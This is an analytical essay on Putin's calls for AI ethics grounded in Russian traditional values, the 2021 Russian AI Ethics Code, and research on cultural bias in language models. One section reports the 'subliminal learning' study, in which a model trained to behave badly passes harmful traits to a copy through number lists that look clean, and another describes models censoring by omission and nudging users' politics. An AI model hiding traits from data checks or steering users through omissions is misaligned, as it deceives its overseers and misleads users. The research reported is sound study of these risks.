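# Putin's call for AI ethics based on Russian traditional values and humanism

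## What Putin said about AI and morality from 2019 to 2021

Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, holds that moral rules should govern artificial intelligence (AI), and that Russian AI should take those rules from Russia's traditional values and from humanism, the view that technology exists to serve human beings. He has set out this position since 2019, mostly in speeches at one annual conference. His early speeches appealed to moral standards common to all humanity. He called for AI models rooted in Russia's "traditional culture" only in November 2023, as the independent Russian news site Meduza reported in *Cancellation in the digital space* (2023).

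### AI Journey and Sber

The conference is AI Journey, which Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, organises in Moscow. The state controls the bank, which has used the name Sber since 2020. The 2019 meeting drew more than 5,000 people from 20 countries, according to the investment portal Invest in Regions. In 2021, 52,000 people from 125 countries registered, according to a newsletter on Russian AI by CNA (2021), a non-profit American research organisation that works for US defence officials. Putin spoke there again at the tenth conference, in November 2025. TASS, the Russian state news agency, covered that speech in *Putin delivering speech at international AI conference in Moscow*.

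Sber has its own stake in the subject because it develops GigaChat, a language model, which is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. Before the 2024 session, Putin toured the GigaChat stand with German Gref, Sber's chief executive, according to the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024). Sber also drafted the first version of the federal project for AI, with a budget of 120 billion roubles, but the government approved only 36.3 billion, according to CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020). The "companies" that Putin asks for moral rules at this conference therefore include a state-controlled one that sells AI and helps to plan public spending on it.

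### The official list of traditional values

In official Russian usage, "traditional values" is short for "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Putin made protecting them a national priority in the National Security Strategy of July 2021 and listed them in Decree 809 in November 2022. The Russian human rights organisation Memorial gives an English version of the list in its article *Will films be banned in Russia from 1 March?* (2026).

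The decree's list has seventeen entries. Seven would suit almost any country: life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, justice, mercy, humanism, and mutual help and respect. Five concern Russia as a nation: patriotism, civic consciousness, serving the Fatherland and taking responsibility for its fate, the unity of Russia's peoples, and historical memory together with the continuity of generations. The other five describe how a person ought to live: a strong family, constructive work, high moral ideals, collectivism, and the spiritual ahead of the material. The decree does not group the entries this way, and it does not rank them, apart from putting the spiritual before the material.

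The decree includes both humanism and human rights in its list of seventeen traditional values. Humanism is therefore one of the traditional values, although the phrase "traditional values and humanism" suggests that it is separate from them. As an entry on the list, it has the same rank as patriotism and collectivism rather than a place above them, so nobody can use it to overrule them.

In the same decree, Putin named threats to these values, including the United States and other unfriendly states, transnational corporations, foreign NGOs and the media. He gave much less guidance on how to tell whether a particular work violates the values. From March 2026 the culture ministry could refuse a distribution certificate to any film that discredits or denies them. Alexander Yushchenko, a deputy committee chairman in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, said experts would decide each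 case individually. Memorial, which opposes the rule, complains that lawmakers have offered no criteria, and Yushchenko's statement largely supports that complaint.

### The three speeches

Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in the Kremlin's *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019). A month later, on 9 November 2019, he suggested that "the professional community and companies" think about a set of moral rules for dealings between humans and AI, but he proposed no rules himself. TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence* gives his reason as "human beings are the highest value". He added that nobody should invent technology for its own sake, and that it should improve the quality of life and create new opportunities for citizens. The wording follows Article 2 of the Russian constitution, which calls human beings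 and their rights and freedoms the highest value.

Putin said much more on 4 December 2020, when he joined the conference by video link. CNA published a long excerpt in English. He began with the question of whether machines could stage an uprising, and said that powerful AI implies machines that teach themselves and that there are risks. He then said that the internet was a new sphere with new systems but had to follow the rules that people apply everywhere else, meaning the law and the "moral and ethical standards that humanity has elaborated over millennia". He then added, "The same applies to artificial intelligence."

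Putin applied the same reasoning, that new activities come under old rules, to his host, Sber. He praised it for becoming an "ecosystem" that could call a taxi or order groceries, but reminded Gref that it was still a bank and had to meet the central bank's requirements.

Putin said that machines would control people "to a large extent", as other modern devices already do, but that in the end people must control the machines. The Russian trade magazine CCT made this last point the headline of its extracts from the speech, *Человек должен контролировать машины* ("Man must control the machines", 2022). Putin compared AI with nuclear energy, where everything depends on the people who use it, and concluded that people should think through the risks beforehand. TASS's *Putin calls for analysis of all AI-related risks* led with that conclusion.

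The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because a reactor does not learn. Later in the same speech Putin urged Russian scientists to work towards "strong" AI, a system that would solve any problem better than a human and keep improving itself, but he did not explain how people would control it. It is reasonable to say that the danger of a tool lies with its user, but Putin assumed this was also true of a self-learning machine when he needed to show it. His practical conclusion that the risks should be considered early still holds, since an unpredictable machine gives even more reason to do so.

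In the question session, a virtual assistant named Afina asked Putin whether an AI could become president. (Gref later said that GPT-3, then the best-known American language model, had composed the question, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence generates question to Putin regarding AI becoming president*.) "I hope not. At any rate, not yet," Putin answered. He said that AI has no heart, soul, compassion or conscience, and that people who hold power over others need all of these. According to Interfax's *Putin explains why AI cannot yet run country* (2020), he also said that a president sometimes has to make decisions, on pensions or health care for instance, that look irrational at first. In his view, these decisions have to take into account history, culture, current practice, and citizens' hopes and expectations, and they make sense because the president acts for living people.

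The two parts of that answer are hard to reconcile. If a ruler needs a conscience and a machine cannot have one, no machine should ever rule, yet Putin said "not yet". When a Swiss scientist compared AI systems to young children, Putin replied that children cannot be president either and that the matter was "currently irrelevant". Since children grow up, this reply also suggests that the obstacle might be temporary. It is unclear from the exchange whether he thought machines would always lack a conscience.

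At the same conference, Putin renewed his request from the year before. He called for an "internal moral and ethical code" for AI and wanted specialists and business to help write it, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*, published the following autumn. In 2021 Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister, described the code as a task Putin had given the AI community, the Moscow university HSE reported.

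Putin spoke at his third AI Journey on 12 November 2021, seventeen days after companies signed the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021). The code's first principle is headed "Human-centered and humanistic approach". Putin's remarks on ethics were short and general. He said the new technologies should "not harm but help people" and help to save the planet. Answering students, he said that anyone who introduces AI must respect people's interests and rights, and that the code should help with this, according to Sber's press release *Tech development must be human-centric* (2021).

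He was more specific about data. He said developers needed access to the state's anonymised records, and citizens needed firm guarantees of privacy. Biometric data should be held in a single state system, with banks given free access to it in encrypted form. Any use would require the person's consent, according to WTCA's *President of Russia at AI Journey at WTC Moscow* (2021), an account from the association to which the conference venue belongs. This was his most concrete description in these years of what putting people first would involve. It protects citizens from companies and intruders, but he set no comparable limit on the state, which would hold the data.

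Putin came close to the later vocabulary once in 2021, when he said that to lead in AI, Russia needed an atmosphere in the family and at school that supports moral values. He was talking about how to bring up the people who would build AI. When he called the great uses of AI "civilizational" challenges, he meant tasks such as protecting the planet and exploring the oceans and space, which countries could manage only by joining forces. He could have used the phrase "traditional values", since the National Security Strategy had made them a state priority four months earlier. But the phrase does not appear in CNA's point-by-point summary of the speech or in the accounts by Sber and the venue.

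### Whether the 2020 speech appealed to traditional values

The published excerpts of Putin's December 2020 speech do not support the common claim that his call for an AI ethics of traditional values and humanism comes from that speech. Neither "traditional values" nor "humanism" appears in CNA's English text, which is almost eight pages long, in the Russian extracts in CCT, or in what Interfax and TASS reported that day.

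CNA cut two passages and the whole question session from its printed excerpt of the 2020 speech. The excerpt omits Putin's request for a moral code, although CNA mentions it in its own summary. The claim that Putin spoke of "traditional values" in this speech lacks support until someone quotes the words from the omitted parts of the Kremlin's transcript.

The speech does express the idea of humanism, though without using the word. Putin closed with the hope of a country where AI "serves people" and helps them reach great goals. He also said that AI should help Russia achieve its national goals and strengthen its position in the world, and that the country should rely on "sovereign technological achievements". Sovereignty here refers to who builds the technology, and he had not yet argued that a foreign system might bring foreign morals with it.

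### One standard for humanity or one for Russia

Taken together, the three speeches amount to an argument, though Putin never set it out in one place:

1. Human beings are the highest value, and technology is worth having so far as it serves them.
2. AI can help people or harm them, and which it does depends on how people use it.
3. Humanity has worked out moral standards over millennia, and a new field of activity does not escape them.
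4. AI is a new field of activity, and an AI system has no conscience with which to apply the standards itself.
5. Therefore people must keep control of AI and hold its use to the standards that humanity already has, and the people who build it should write down what this requires.

Putin's argument depends most on its third premise, that humanity has a single set of standards. This is open to doubt, given how far moral traditions disagree about sex, blasphemy or obedience to the state. But the argument needs agreement only about the harms he mentioned, such as leaks of personal data, and there is probably enough of that. A more practical difficulty is that ancient standards are very general. They forbid carelessness with other people's lives, but a hospital cannot use them to decide how many errors to accept from a program that reads lung scans, which is a fair reason to ask for a code.

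None of these premises mentions Russia. One could say that a chatbot should not deceive its users because deceit wrongs people, whoever they are, or because Russian tradition condemns deceit. A Russian official who gives the first reason can object when an American model deceives Americans, but has to accept the same objection from an American about a Russian model. An official who gives the second reason has no grounds to complain about what American models do in America, but can dismiss foreign complaints about Russian ones.

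A country can hold both views if its own values are a local form of the shared ones. Russians would then have learned mercy and justice from Russian tradition, much as other peoples learned them from theirs. A defender of Decree 809 can cite its entries on humanism and human rights as evidence. National custom could also settle what shared morality leaves open, such as how formally a chatbot should address an old person. But when a national value conflicts with a shared standard, the shared standard has to prevail, because otherwise it would no longer apply to everyone.

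Decree 809's list contains no such rule. If a young man asked a language model about lawful alternatives to military service, two values on the list would conflict: human rights and freedoms would favour an honest account of his options, while service to the Fatherland would favour persuading him to serve. The example is plausible because, as Memorial notes, the Russian authorities count negative attitudes to military service among the results of attacks on traditional values.

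Putin's answer to Afina suggests how a national claim could grow out of the universal one. If good decisions for a country must draw on its history and culture, an AI that makes some of those decisions without knowing either will serve the country's people badly. In 2020 he used this reasoning to argue against having a machine as president. He did not ask, in the remarks that Interfax and CNA published, that machines learn Russian values.

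## The AI Ethics Code of 2021

Russian companies signed an AI ethics code in Moscow on 26 October 2021, almost eleven months after Putin renewed his request for a moral code. TASS reported that the AI Alliance, an association of technology companies, had written it with the Economic Development Ministry and the Analytical Center, a research body that works for the government. The Alliance's members signed first: Sber, Gazprom Neft, Yandex, VK, MTS and the Russian Direct Investment Fund. The state nuclear company Rosatom, the telecoms company Rostelecom and several leading universities joined them.

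According to HSE University, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said that the code fully complied with Putin's request and that about 500 experts had worked on it. Tatyana Matveeva, from the president's office, said that a signed code would also help Russian developers win acceptance in foreign markets.

The code had other origins besides Putin's request. The business newspaper Kommersant (2021) reported that the national AI strategy of 2019 and the federal AI project already provided for one, and that three companies, including Sberbank and Yandex, had their own rules. Putin added presidential backing in December 2020. Abramova, Milyaeva and colleagues (2021), in *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, describe the following months as a search for compromise between the state, universities and business. They work at MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university, and Anna Abramova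 now sits on the commission that administers the code.

### Individual rights and the traditions of many peoples

Unlike Decree 809, the code ranks its values. Under clause 1.1 of the AI Alliance's text, the rights and freedoms of the individual should have "the greatest value". Developers should also consider people's cognitive and creative abilities; moral, spiritual and cultural values; cultural and linguistic diversity; and the traditions and foundations of "nations, peoples and ethnic and social groups". The clause makes this humanistic approach the central test of ethical conduct.

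Under the code, a developer who has to choose between a right and a tradition should therefore put the right first. The young man who asks a language model about lawful alternatives to military service should get an honest account of them, with nothing left out for the sake of service to the Fatherland. Clause 1.2 strengthens his case by requiring developers to take "all necessary measures" to preserve people's free will and right to choose.

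However, the code protects him only as long as no law covers the matter. It applies to matters that Russian legislation and technical regulations do not yet address, and clause 1.3 requires developers to obey the law in everything they do. If parliament forbade chatbots to describe the alternatives, the young man could not use the code to challenge the ban.

Clause 1.1 does not tie the traditions it mentions to any particular country, so Tatars and Yakuts can appeal to it as much as Russians can. An official from Tatarstan gave Kommersant a modest example of what this might mean in practice, saying that the republic is introducing digital services in two languages. The code mentions Russia as a source of laws and "national priorities" but never uses the phrase "traditional values". Its closest link to those values is a list of documents that the drafters took into account, which includes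 the National Security Strategy, where traditional values are a priority. But this reference does not give those values any rank or require anything of developers.

### Discrimination, responsibility and "strong" AI

Clause 1.4 deals with discrimination. Developers should check that their algorithms and data "do not intentionally discriminate", and the code encourages them to build tools that find and prevent discrimination by race, nationality, gender, religion, age, social status or political views. The inclusion of political views is notable because government bodies helped write the code. The check covers only intentional discrimination, and the clause merely encourages developers to address unintentional discrimination. Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex and supports the code, told Kommersant that discrimination is often unintentional. A model may pick up a telephone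 number or a name that reveals a person's nationality, and adapt to it without the developer noticing.

The AI Ethics Code of 2021 is stricter about responsibility. It forbids developers to hand "responsible moral choice" to a machine, and it requires that a person or an organisation always answer for what the machine does. This agrees with Putin's view that AI has no conscience, but the code leaves out his "not yet", which hinted that this might change.

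Clause 2.9 concerns "strong" AI, the self-improving kind that Putin had urged Russian scientists to work towards. Under the clause, developers should cooperate to identify the threats it might pose, and the state should control its use. The clause does not name an agency to exercise that control, give a test for when a system counts as strong, or limit what the state may do with one.

### A credit-scoring model under the code

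Joining the code is voluntary. An organisation applies to a commission, which enters it in a public register. The organisation then appoints an ethics officer, within two months if possible. The AI Alliance runs the commission's secretariat. The code does not cover military systems.

Suppose a bank joins the code and then trains a model to decide who gets a loan. Nobody tells the model to consider nationality, but it learns to do so from applicants' names and refuses Central Asians more often than Russians with the same income. The bank has not broken the firm part of clause 1.4, because it did not intend to discriminate. The code encourages the bank to look for such patterns, to assess the risk to people's rights and, in special cases, to bring in an outside assessor, provided that this does not endanger its trade secrets. The bank should also let a person cancel the model's decision, "where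 reasonably applicable".

The code also encourages the bank to tell applicants that they are dealing with a machine when their rights are at stake. The commission has since qualified this in the questions and answers on the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* website, where it calls such disclosure desirable but opposes requiring it everywhere.

Clause 1.4 also exempts rules that a company openly declares for different groups of users. The exemption makes sense for a student discount, but a bank that announced stricter scoring for pensioners could argue that this was segmentation, which the clause does not count as discrimination. The clause therefore comes close to allowing banks to discriminate in lending as long as they publish their rules.

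Alexander Tormasov, the rector of Innopolis University, proposed a better safeguard in Kommersant. He said that anyone who calls a technology ethical should supply tests to prove it, such as a test that a lending algorithm approves loans regardless of sex and nationality. He wanted different people to write the tests, apply them and check the results, and a special commission to decide which results were acceptable. Such a test would detect bias in a bank's model whether or not the bank intended it.

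If the bank does nothing, a refused applicant can write to the commission, which promises to review and answer every message. The commission might add the case to a collection of bad practices. The authorities may consider a company's compliance when they award support, so the bank could lose a subsidy. But the code doesn't provide for fines, compensation or removal from the register. For anything more, the applicant would have to rely on ordinary Russian law. If the bank were Sberbank, the complaint would go to a commission chaired by one of the bank's managers, Andrey Neznamov.

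### Signatories and the White Paper

The number of signatories has grown quickly. The AI Alliance's *AI Journey* (2023) announcement reported more than 330 in November 2023, 27 of them foreign. The Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) reported over 900 by June 2025, more than 80 of them foreign. The total on the code's website reached 1,294 in April 2026. About a third of these, 423 organisations, joined at a technology congress in 2024, so mass signing ceremonies account for much of the growth.

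Russian officials treat the foreign signatures as recognition from abroad, which overstates their significance. The AI Alliance's list from June 2025 includes many African firms and universities, such as Kampala International University, and its list from November 2024 also includes Sber's own Belarusian bank. The code defines "AI actors" as those who work on systems used in Russia or on people there, so it does not apply to a Ugandan university with no such system. That university's signature may express goodwill towards Russia, but it is poor evidence that the code has changed how anyone builds AI.

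The commission has also produced guidelines on recommender systems, self-driving transport and digital replicas of people, as well as a separate code for health care, according to the Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025), a promotional account. The largest publication is the AI Alliance's *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024), which discusses 42 issues and draws on more than 90 experts. Three of its four editors work at Sberbank and the fourth, Krainov, works at Yandex, according to the AI Alliance's *Team of contributors* (2025). The AI Alliance (2024) introduced the book as a starting point for discussion, not a set of definitive answers. An ethics officer at the bank could use it to see that name data is a problem, but would still have to persuade the bank to act.

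### Whether companies can regulate themselves

The most serious objection to the code is that companies face no penalty for breaking it. Its defenders reply that companies have their own reasons to comply. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chairman, told Kommersant that large corporations had lost customers and share value because of ethical failures. Vyacheslav Nikolaev, the head of MTS, thought business should restrain itself without waiting for binding rules. Krainov said the code helps developers avoid repeating mistakes and lets companies tell the public "we are good".

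Krainov's second reason counts against the code. Signing is free and signatories can't lose their status, so a careless bank can say "we are good" as easily as a careful one. Vedyakhin's argument holds only where customers find out about a failure, and an applicant refused a loan rarely learns how the model treated other people.

Buyers could put more pressure on developers than the public can. Yakov Somov, who runs the education company Lektorium, said a start-up should "ignore ethics" and seek profit, leaving moral questions to the state and large corporations. Andzhey Arshavsky of Gazprom Neft disagreed, because a company has to be sure that any system it buys does no harm. If the large signatories refused to buy from careless suppliers, the code would have force even without a penalty clause. Kommersant found that Russian companies did not require this of suppliers in 2021, although participants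 in the discussion expected they might.

Another defence is that a voluntary code helps prepare for later legislation. Abramova and colleagues argue that hasty legislation on a new technology can hold back progress, and Ruslan Ibragimov of HSE University expected the code's provisions to become part of technical standards and legislation. Realnoe Vremya's *Russia thinks about accountability mechanism for AI mistakes* reports that officials later discussed writing the code into law, along with compensation for damage caused by AI. Binding rules followed in 2026. This is a good argument for starting with a voluntary code, but it implies that such a code is not enough.

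Many specialists had reached that view before the signing. The Council of Europe's AI committee surveyed 260 experts, and Kommersant summarised the results. Most wanted stricter state regulation and thought existing recommendations were too weak for practical problems. They wanted organisations to have to prove that the algorithms they use are safe, and people to have a right to human review of the algorithms' decisions. The survey was not about the Russian code, but the refused applicant has neither protection.

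A second objection is that the companies judge themselves. The commission's 23 members include managers from Sberbank, Yandex, MTS and Beeline, as well as lawyers, doctors and academics. This mix is defensible for writing guidance, since developers know where their systems go wrong, but harder to defend for checking compliance. Neznamov, the commission's chairman, also belongs to the working group that assesses whether members follow the code, the kind of overlap Tormasov wanted to avoid.

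The code barely addresses the state as a user of AI. State bodies can sign, and some have, but no clause covers surveillance or any other use specific to governments. The code also excludes military systems, which is more common, and the European Union's AI Act does the same. Clause 2.4, which forbids any system capable of purposefully harming human life, therefore does not apply to weapons.

### Comparison with the UNESCO Recommendation

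UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, a few weeks after the Russian code was signed. Like the Russian code, it is voluntary. Chernyshenko said that the code's principles complied with the Recommendation. *Conference Results on “National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation”* (Pankova, 2023) records that other officials went further in 2023. Tatiana Dovgalenko of Russia's UNESCO commission said that Russia had begun to carry out the Recommendation through the code before UNESCO formally adopted it. This is possible, since UNESCO had been preparing the text for two years. But Pankova, who works at Abramova's centre at MGIMO, reports these claims without comparing the two documents clause by clause.

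The officials are right that the two texts agree on general principles. Both put human rights first, forbid harm, oppose discrimination, protect personal data and keep responsibility with humans. They differ where UNESCO's members asked something of governments. According to Kommersant, the Recommendation says that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour. The Russian code contains neither prohibition, so a Russian company could follow every clause and still sell the state a surveillance system that the Recommendation rules out. UNESCO also made gender equality and the environment separate areas of policy, whereas the Russian code mentions gender only in its list of grounds for discrimination and the environment only as something that AI must not damage.

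### The council with religious representatives

The AI Alliance has since involved religious leaders in the code's implementation by setting up an Advisory Council on Ethics in AI. Judging by the order of the news on the code's website, the council first met between September 2025 and April 2026. The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council* page describes the council's purpose as harmony between progress and "the spiritual foundations of society", and invites the public to send in moral questions about technology.

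The council has thirty members. Twenty-two of them also sit on the code's commission, and another is the commission's executive secretary. The remaining seven represent religions. Five come from the Russian Orthodox Church and its academies, one is a rabbi and one is a mufti. No member represents Buddhism, although the preamble to Russia's 1997 law on religion names it alongside Christianity, Islam and Judaism. The council's web page has a heading for documents but lists no titles under it.

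The religious members cannot outvote the others, and clause 1.1 still puts individual rights above tradition, but they could change how the commission reads the clause. The code requires developers to take "moral, spiritual and cultural values" into account without saying whose, and a council with five Orthodox members and no Buddhist may well interpret those values more narrowly than the drafters did. By contrast, the Alliance's International Expert Council, with 40 members from 23 countries, plans a document on how different cultures interpret universal ethical principles. That approach treats national values as local forms of shared ones, which is compatible with both the code and Putin's early speeches.

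## The 2023 speech and the claim that foreign AI carries foreign values

Putin spoke at the AI Journey conference on 24 November 2023, two years after companies signed the AI Ethics Code. He argued that foreign models carry foreign values and that Russia therefore needs models based on its own values.

### The speech of 24 November 2023

Putin first ruled out bans. According to Meduza, he said that if Russia banned a technology, others would develop it elsewhere and Russia would fall behind. He wanted traditional culture to act as the "ethical regulator" of technological progress instead, and he cited the ideals of goodness and respect for humanity in Tolstoy, Dostoevsky and Chekhov, and in the science-fiction writers Belyayev and Yefremov. In Meduza's account, this was the closest he came to humanism in the speech. HSE's *Artificial Intelligence Tested by Kant Philosophy* records that Deputy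 Prime Minister Chernyshenko later repeated the "ethical regulator" idea and explicitly named humanism among Russia's values.

Putin then made two complaints about Western systems. One was that if developers give an algorithm only English-language data, it may behave as if Russian science, music and literature did not exist. He called this "cancellation in the digital space" and a form of xenophobia that could harm other cultures too. He was referring to search engines as well as language models, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023).

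Putin also complained that many systems learn from Western data and serve the Western market, so they reflect "that part of Western ethics" to which Russia objects. The American newspaper Daily Journal printed the remark, in which he did not specify which part he meant.

He concluded that a foreign monopoly on such technology in Russia was "unacceptable, dangerous and impermissible", as translated in TASS's *West's monopoly on AI 'dangerous' — Putin*. He wanted humanities specialists to join the work, and libraries and archives to supply training data promptly and free of charge. He said Russian models should reflect the "wisdom of all world civilizations", but that the research should be based on traditional values and the languages of Russia's peoples.

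Those last two demands can fit together because developers build a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict text in a huge collection, which gives it most of its knowledge. Then they train it to favour some answers over others, using example answers and people's ratings, in a process called alignment. A model could therefore learn about every civilisation in the first stage and acquire Russian values in the second. This means Putin's two complaints need different remedies. Adding Russian books to the training text would help a model that lacks information about a Russian composer, but what it says about divorce or war depends much more on the people who align it.

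The books might also teach a model values that conflict with the official ones. Tolstoy spent his last decades urging men to refuse military service. A model that learned respect for humanity from him might give a young man asking about lawful alternatives to service more encouragement than is consistent with Decree 809's entry on serving the Fatherland.

### From "good and evil" to a "value code"

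Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin made the claim more sharply in 2024, when he told an international forum that GigaChat and ChatGPT represent "fundamentally divergent worldviews" and a different understanding of good and evil, according to Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026). This is more plausible as a claim about questions on which societies disagree, such as sexual morality, religion or the war in Ukraine. Taken literally, it is hard to believe, since either chatbot will tell a user that theft and cruelty are wrong.

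Putin told the Valdai Discussion Club, a forum for Russian and foreign experts, that most AI platforms were foreign and that Russia had to develop its own "sovereign AI", HSE reported. At AI Journey in November 2025, he said that language models could influence people's values and worldview, and warned against critical dependence on foreign ones.

His fullest statement came at AI Journey on 26 November 2026. According to the state news agency RIA Novosti, he said that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly suggests them to millions of people and shapes their consciousness and "value code". The word he used for "foreign", *chuzhoi*, also means "someone else's".

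Putin now cited research from that year, which he said had confirmed what people had previously feared by intuition, according to the state broadcaster's site Vesti. Parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, reported that he was referring to how one model can pass its traits and preferences through data to another with a similar architecture. The tabloid Life.ru identified this as "subliminal learning".

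The state broadcaster RT quoted Putin as saying that Russia must itself decide the requirements for the "safety, quality and behaviour" of its foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products. He also said that public bodies and cultural institutions should digitise more material for training, because the "sovereignty of our thinking" was at stake as well as technological independence. Kommersant reported that he wanted Russia to demonstrate the superiority of its values as well as preserve them, an aim absent from the accounts of the 2023 speech.

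Kommersant reported that Putin also warned that foreigners might "press a button" and stop everything working, or secretly use software for their own ends, and that he recalled how foreign companies had left Russia. These are sound reasons for wanting a domestic supplier, but they are unrelated to a model's values. An American company could switch off a model whose answers fit every value listed in Decree 809, but not a liberal model running on Russian computers.

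### Whether models share their makers' values

Researchers have tested the first part of Putin's claim by giving language models the questionnaires that sociologists give to people. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs, with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's. The correlation was about −0.7, which is strong for data of this kind.

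*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models' answers to ten survey questions with data from 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers were close to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then added a one-sentence instruction to answer as a person from a particular country would. With the three newer models, this brought the answers closer to those of real respondents for 71 to 81 per cent of the countries. For the rest, the bias stayed the same or grew.

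Survey answers are weak evidence of how a model responds when asked about history. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked models from several regions to describe about 4,000 politically relevant people in the six official languages of the United Nations, and measured how favourable each description was. Models from different regions described the same people more or less favourably, in line with the outlook of the region where each was built.

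This supports Putin's claim, but two other results of the same study complicate it. The American models differed from one another on progressive values, so Russian users do not get a single "Western ethics" from them. The same model also gave different assessments in different languages, so a Russian who writes to ChatGPT in Russian may get a different judgement from an American who writes in English.

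Russian researchers similarly found that the language of a question affected the answer more than the choice of model did, the business magazine Profile reported in August 2026. They also found that models absorb the values of the people who train them, above all during alignment, and that GigaChat and YandexGPT, which their makers align inside Russia, reproduce the Russian context more accurately. If these findings are right, Putin is correct that origin matters, but he gives it too much weight.

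The second part of his claim is that users absorb a model's slant. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans, both Democrats and Republicans, discuss political questions with a liberal, a conservative or a neutral model. People who talked to a slanted model moved towards its position, even when it ran against their own party. The experiment shows that a short conversation can change what people say about an issue, but it was too short to show whether years of asking a chatbot for recipes and tax advice would change a person's "value code".

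### Subliminal learning

Putin's 2026 remark appears to echo *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a paper by Cloud, Le and colleagues. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards, although the lists never mentioned owls.

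The team got a more worrying result with a model they had trained to behave badly. A copy trained on that model's lists of numbers also gave some harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A developer who read the training data would have found nothing wrong with it.

This happens because the copy and its teacher started from the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When the copy learns to imitate the teacher's number lists, its weights move in roughly the same direction as the teacher's had, so it also picks up the liking for owls. The researchers proved a version of this mathematically for a single small step of training. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

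Putin's phrase "similar architecture" is therefore too broad. Architecture is a model's design, and two models with the same design can start from different weights. In a further test on small image-recognition networks, the hidden transfer failed when the starting weights differed. So if Sber built a model from scratch and trained it on ChatGPT's number lists, this research gives no reason to expect the model to acquire American preferences. But if Sber trained it on ChatGPT's essays about politics, the model could pick up the opinions expressed in them.

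The finding applies to a common situation in Russia, where a company downloads a foreign model and trains it further on text written by another version of the same model. The company's model could inherit traits that no check of the text would reveal. Putin's call to digitise archives makes sense here, because books written by people carry no hidden traces of another model.

But the experiment does not support the claim he cited it for, about millions of users. People do not have a model's starting weights, so they cannot acquire a preference for owls from a list of numbers. If a chatbot influences them, it does so through what it tells them and what it leaves out, and the evidence for that comes from studies such as Fisher's.

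### What Russian models leave out

A Russian model can influence its users by the same means. Noels, Bied and colleagues (*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, 2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about a wide range of political figures, again in the six UN languages. They counted refusals and stock replies as "hard" censorship, and answers that omitted or played down important facts as "soft" censorship. They found some censorship everywhere, but companies mostly aimed it at their domestic audience.

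That result complicates Putin's argument. He fears influence that users do not notice. Users can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but an omission is much harder to see, and a domestic company has more reason than a foreign one to omit what the domestic government dislikes. A Russian who wants an account of a Russian politician may therefore do better with a foreign model, and an American might have reason to consult a foreign one about American politics.

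### From biased models to official values

The evidence gives Russia good reason to want models that handle its languages and history well, and to distrust a market in which two or three American companies answer everyone's questions. Both are reasons to want a variety of models. Putin proposed something similar in November 2026, when he said that phone users should be able to choose among AI models, including Russian ones, instead of getting a single preinstalled foreign app. The Belarusian opposition site Charter 97 took this as a hint that Russians should use devices with domestic models already installed. But the words it quotes describe a choice, and a real choice would address the complaint about monopoly well.

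The claim that the state should decide how Russian models behave goes further. Putin's defenders can argue that no model is neutral, that somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer, and that a government accountable to its citizens has a better claim to do so than a company in California. This argument is serious, and a democratic government could make it too, but its strength depends on whether citizens can criticise and reverse the government's choices. The Daily Journal's report on the 2023 speech noted that Putin had promoted traditional values during a long crackdown on the opposition and civil society.

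The argument also depends on Russians sharing the official values. Russia has long appeared among the more secular countries on the cultural map that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, and among those where people put economic and physical security first. Decree 809 puts the spiritual before the material. A model that answered as Russians do would therefore differ from one that answered as the decree prescribes. The studies that found a Western bias measured how far models' answers were from what people in each country believe, so they provide evidence for the first kind of model but not the second.

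For a Russian who does not share the decree's priorities, a model aligned to it would also be trained on *chuzhie* (someone else's) values. Putin came close to this point on 1 October 2026, when he warned the Valdai club about "digital totalitarianism". According to Life.ru, he meant that people might lose their individuality and obey algorithms set by someone else. The news site Moscow 24 reported that he called the prospect anti-human and a dead end. This is the humanism of his early speeches, and by that standard hidden influence is wrong whoever exercises it. To exempt the Russian state, he would have to show that people keep their freedom when their own government sets the algorithm.

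### Dubow on authoritarian control

Ben Dubow's critique, *Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence For Dictators* (2023), appeared in the independent Moscow Times a week after the 2023 speech. Dubow predicted that Putin would use "AI ethics" to seek standards under which AI only reinforces authoritarian rule. He expected Putin to pursue these standards with China's help and through BRICS, the group of large non-Western economies that Russia was about to chair.

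Dubow thought Russian rules would probably follow the Chinese pattern. Chinese developers had to test random samples of their training text and reject the data if more than 5 per cent of the samples contained forbidden content. They also had to ask the model thousands of sensitive questions, and it could refuse no more than 5 per cent of them. The limit on refusals pushes developers towards models that answer smoothly in an approved way, which is the soft censorship that users are least likely to notice. Dubow thought that Russian models would "certainly fail" this requirement, though he gave no test results.

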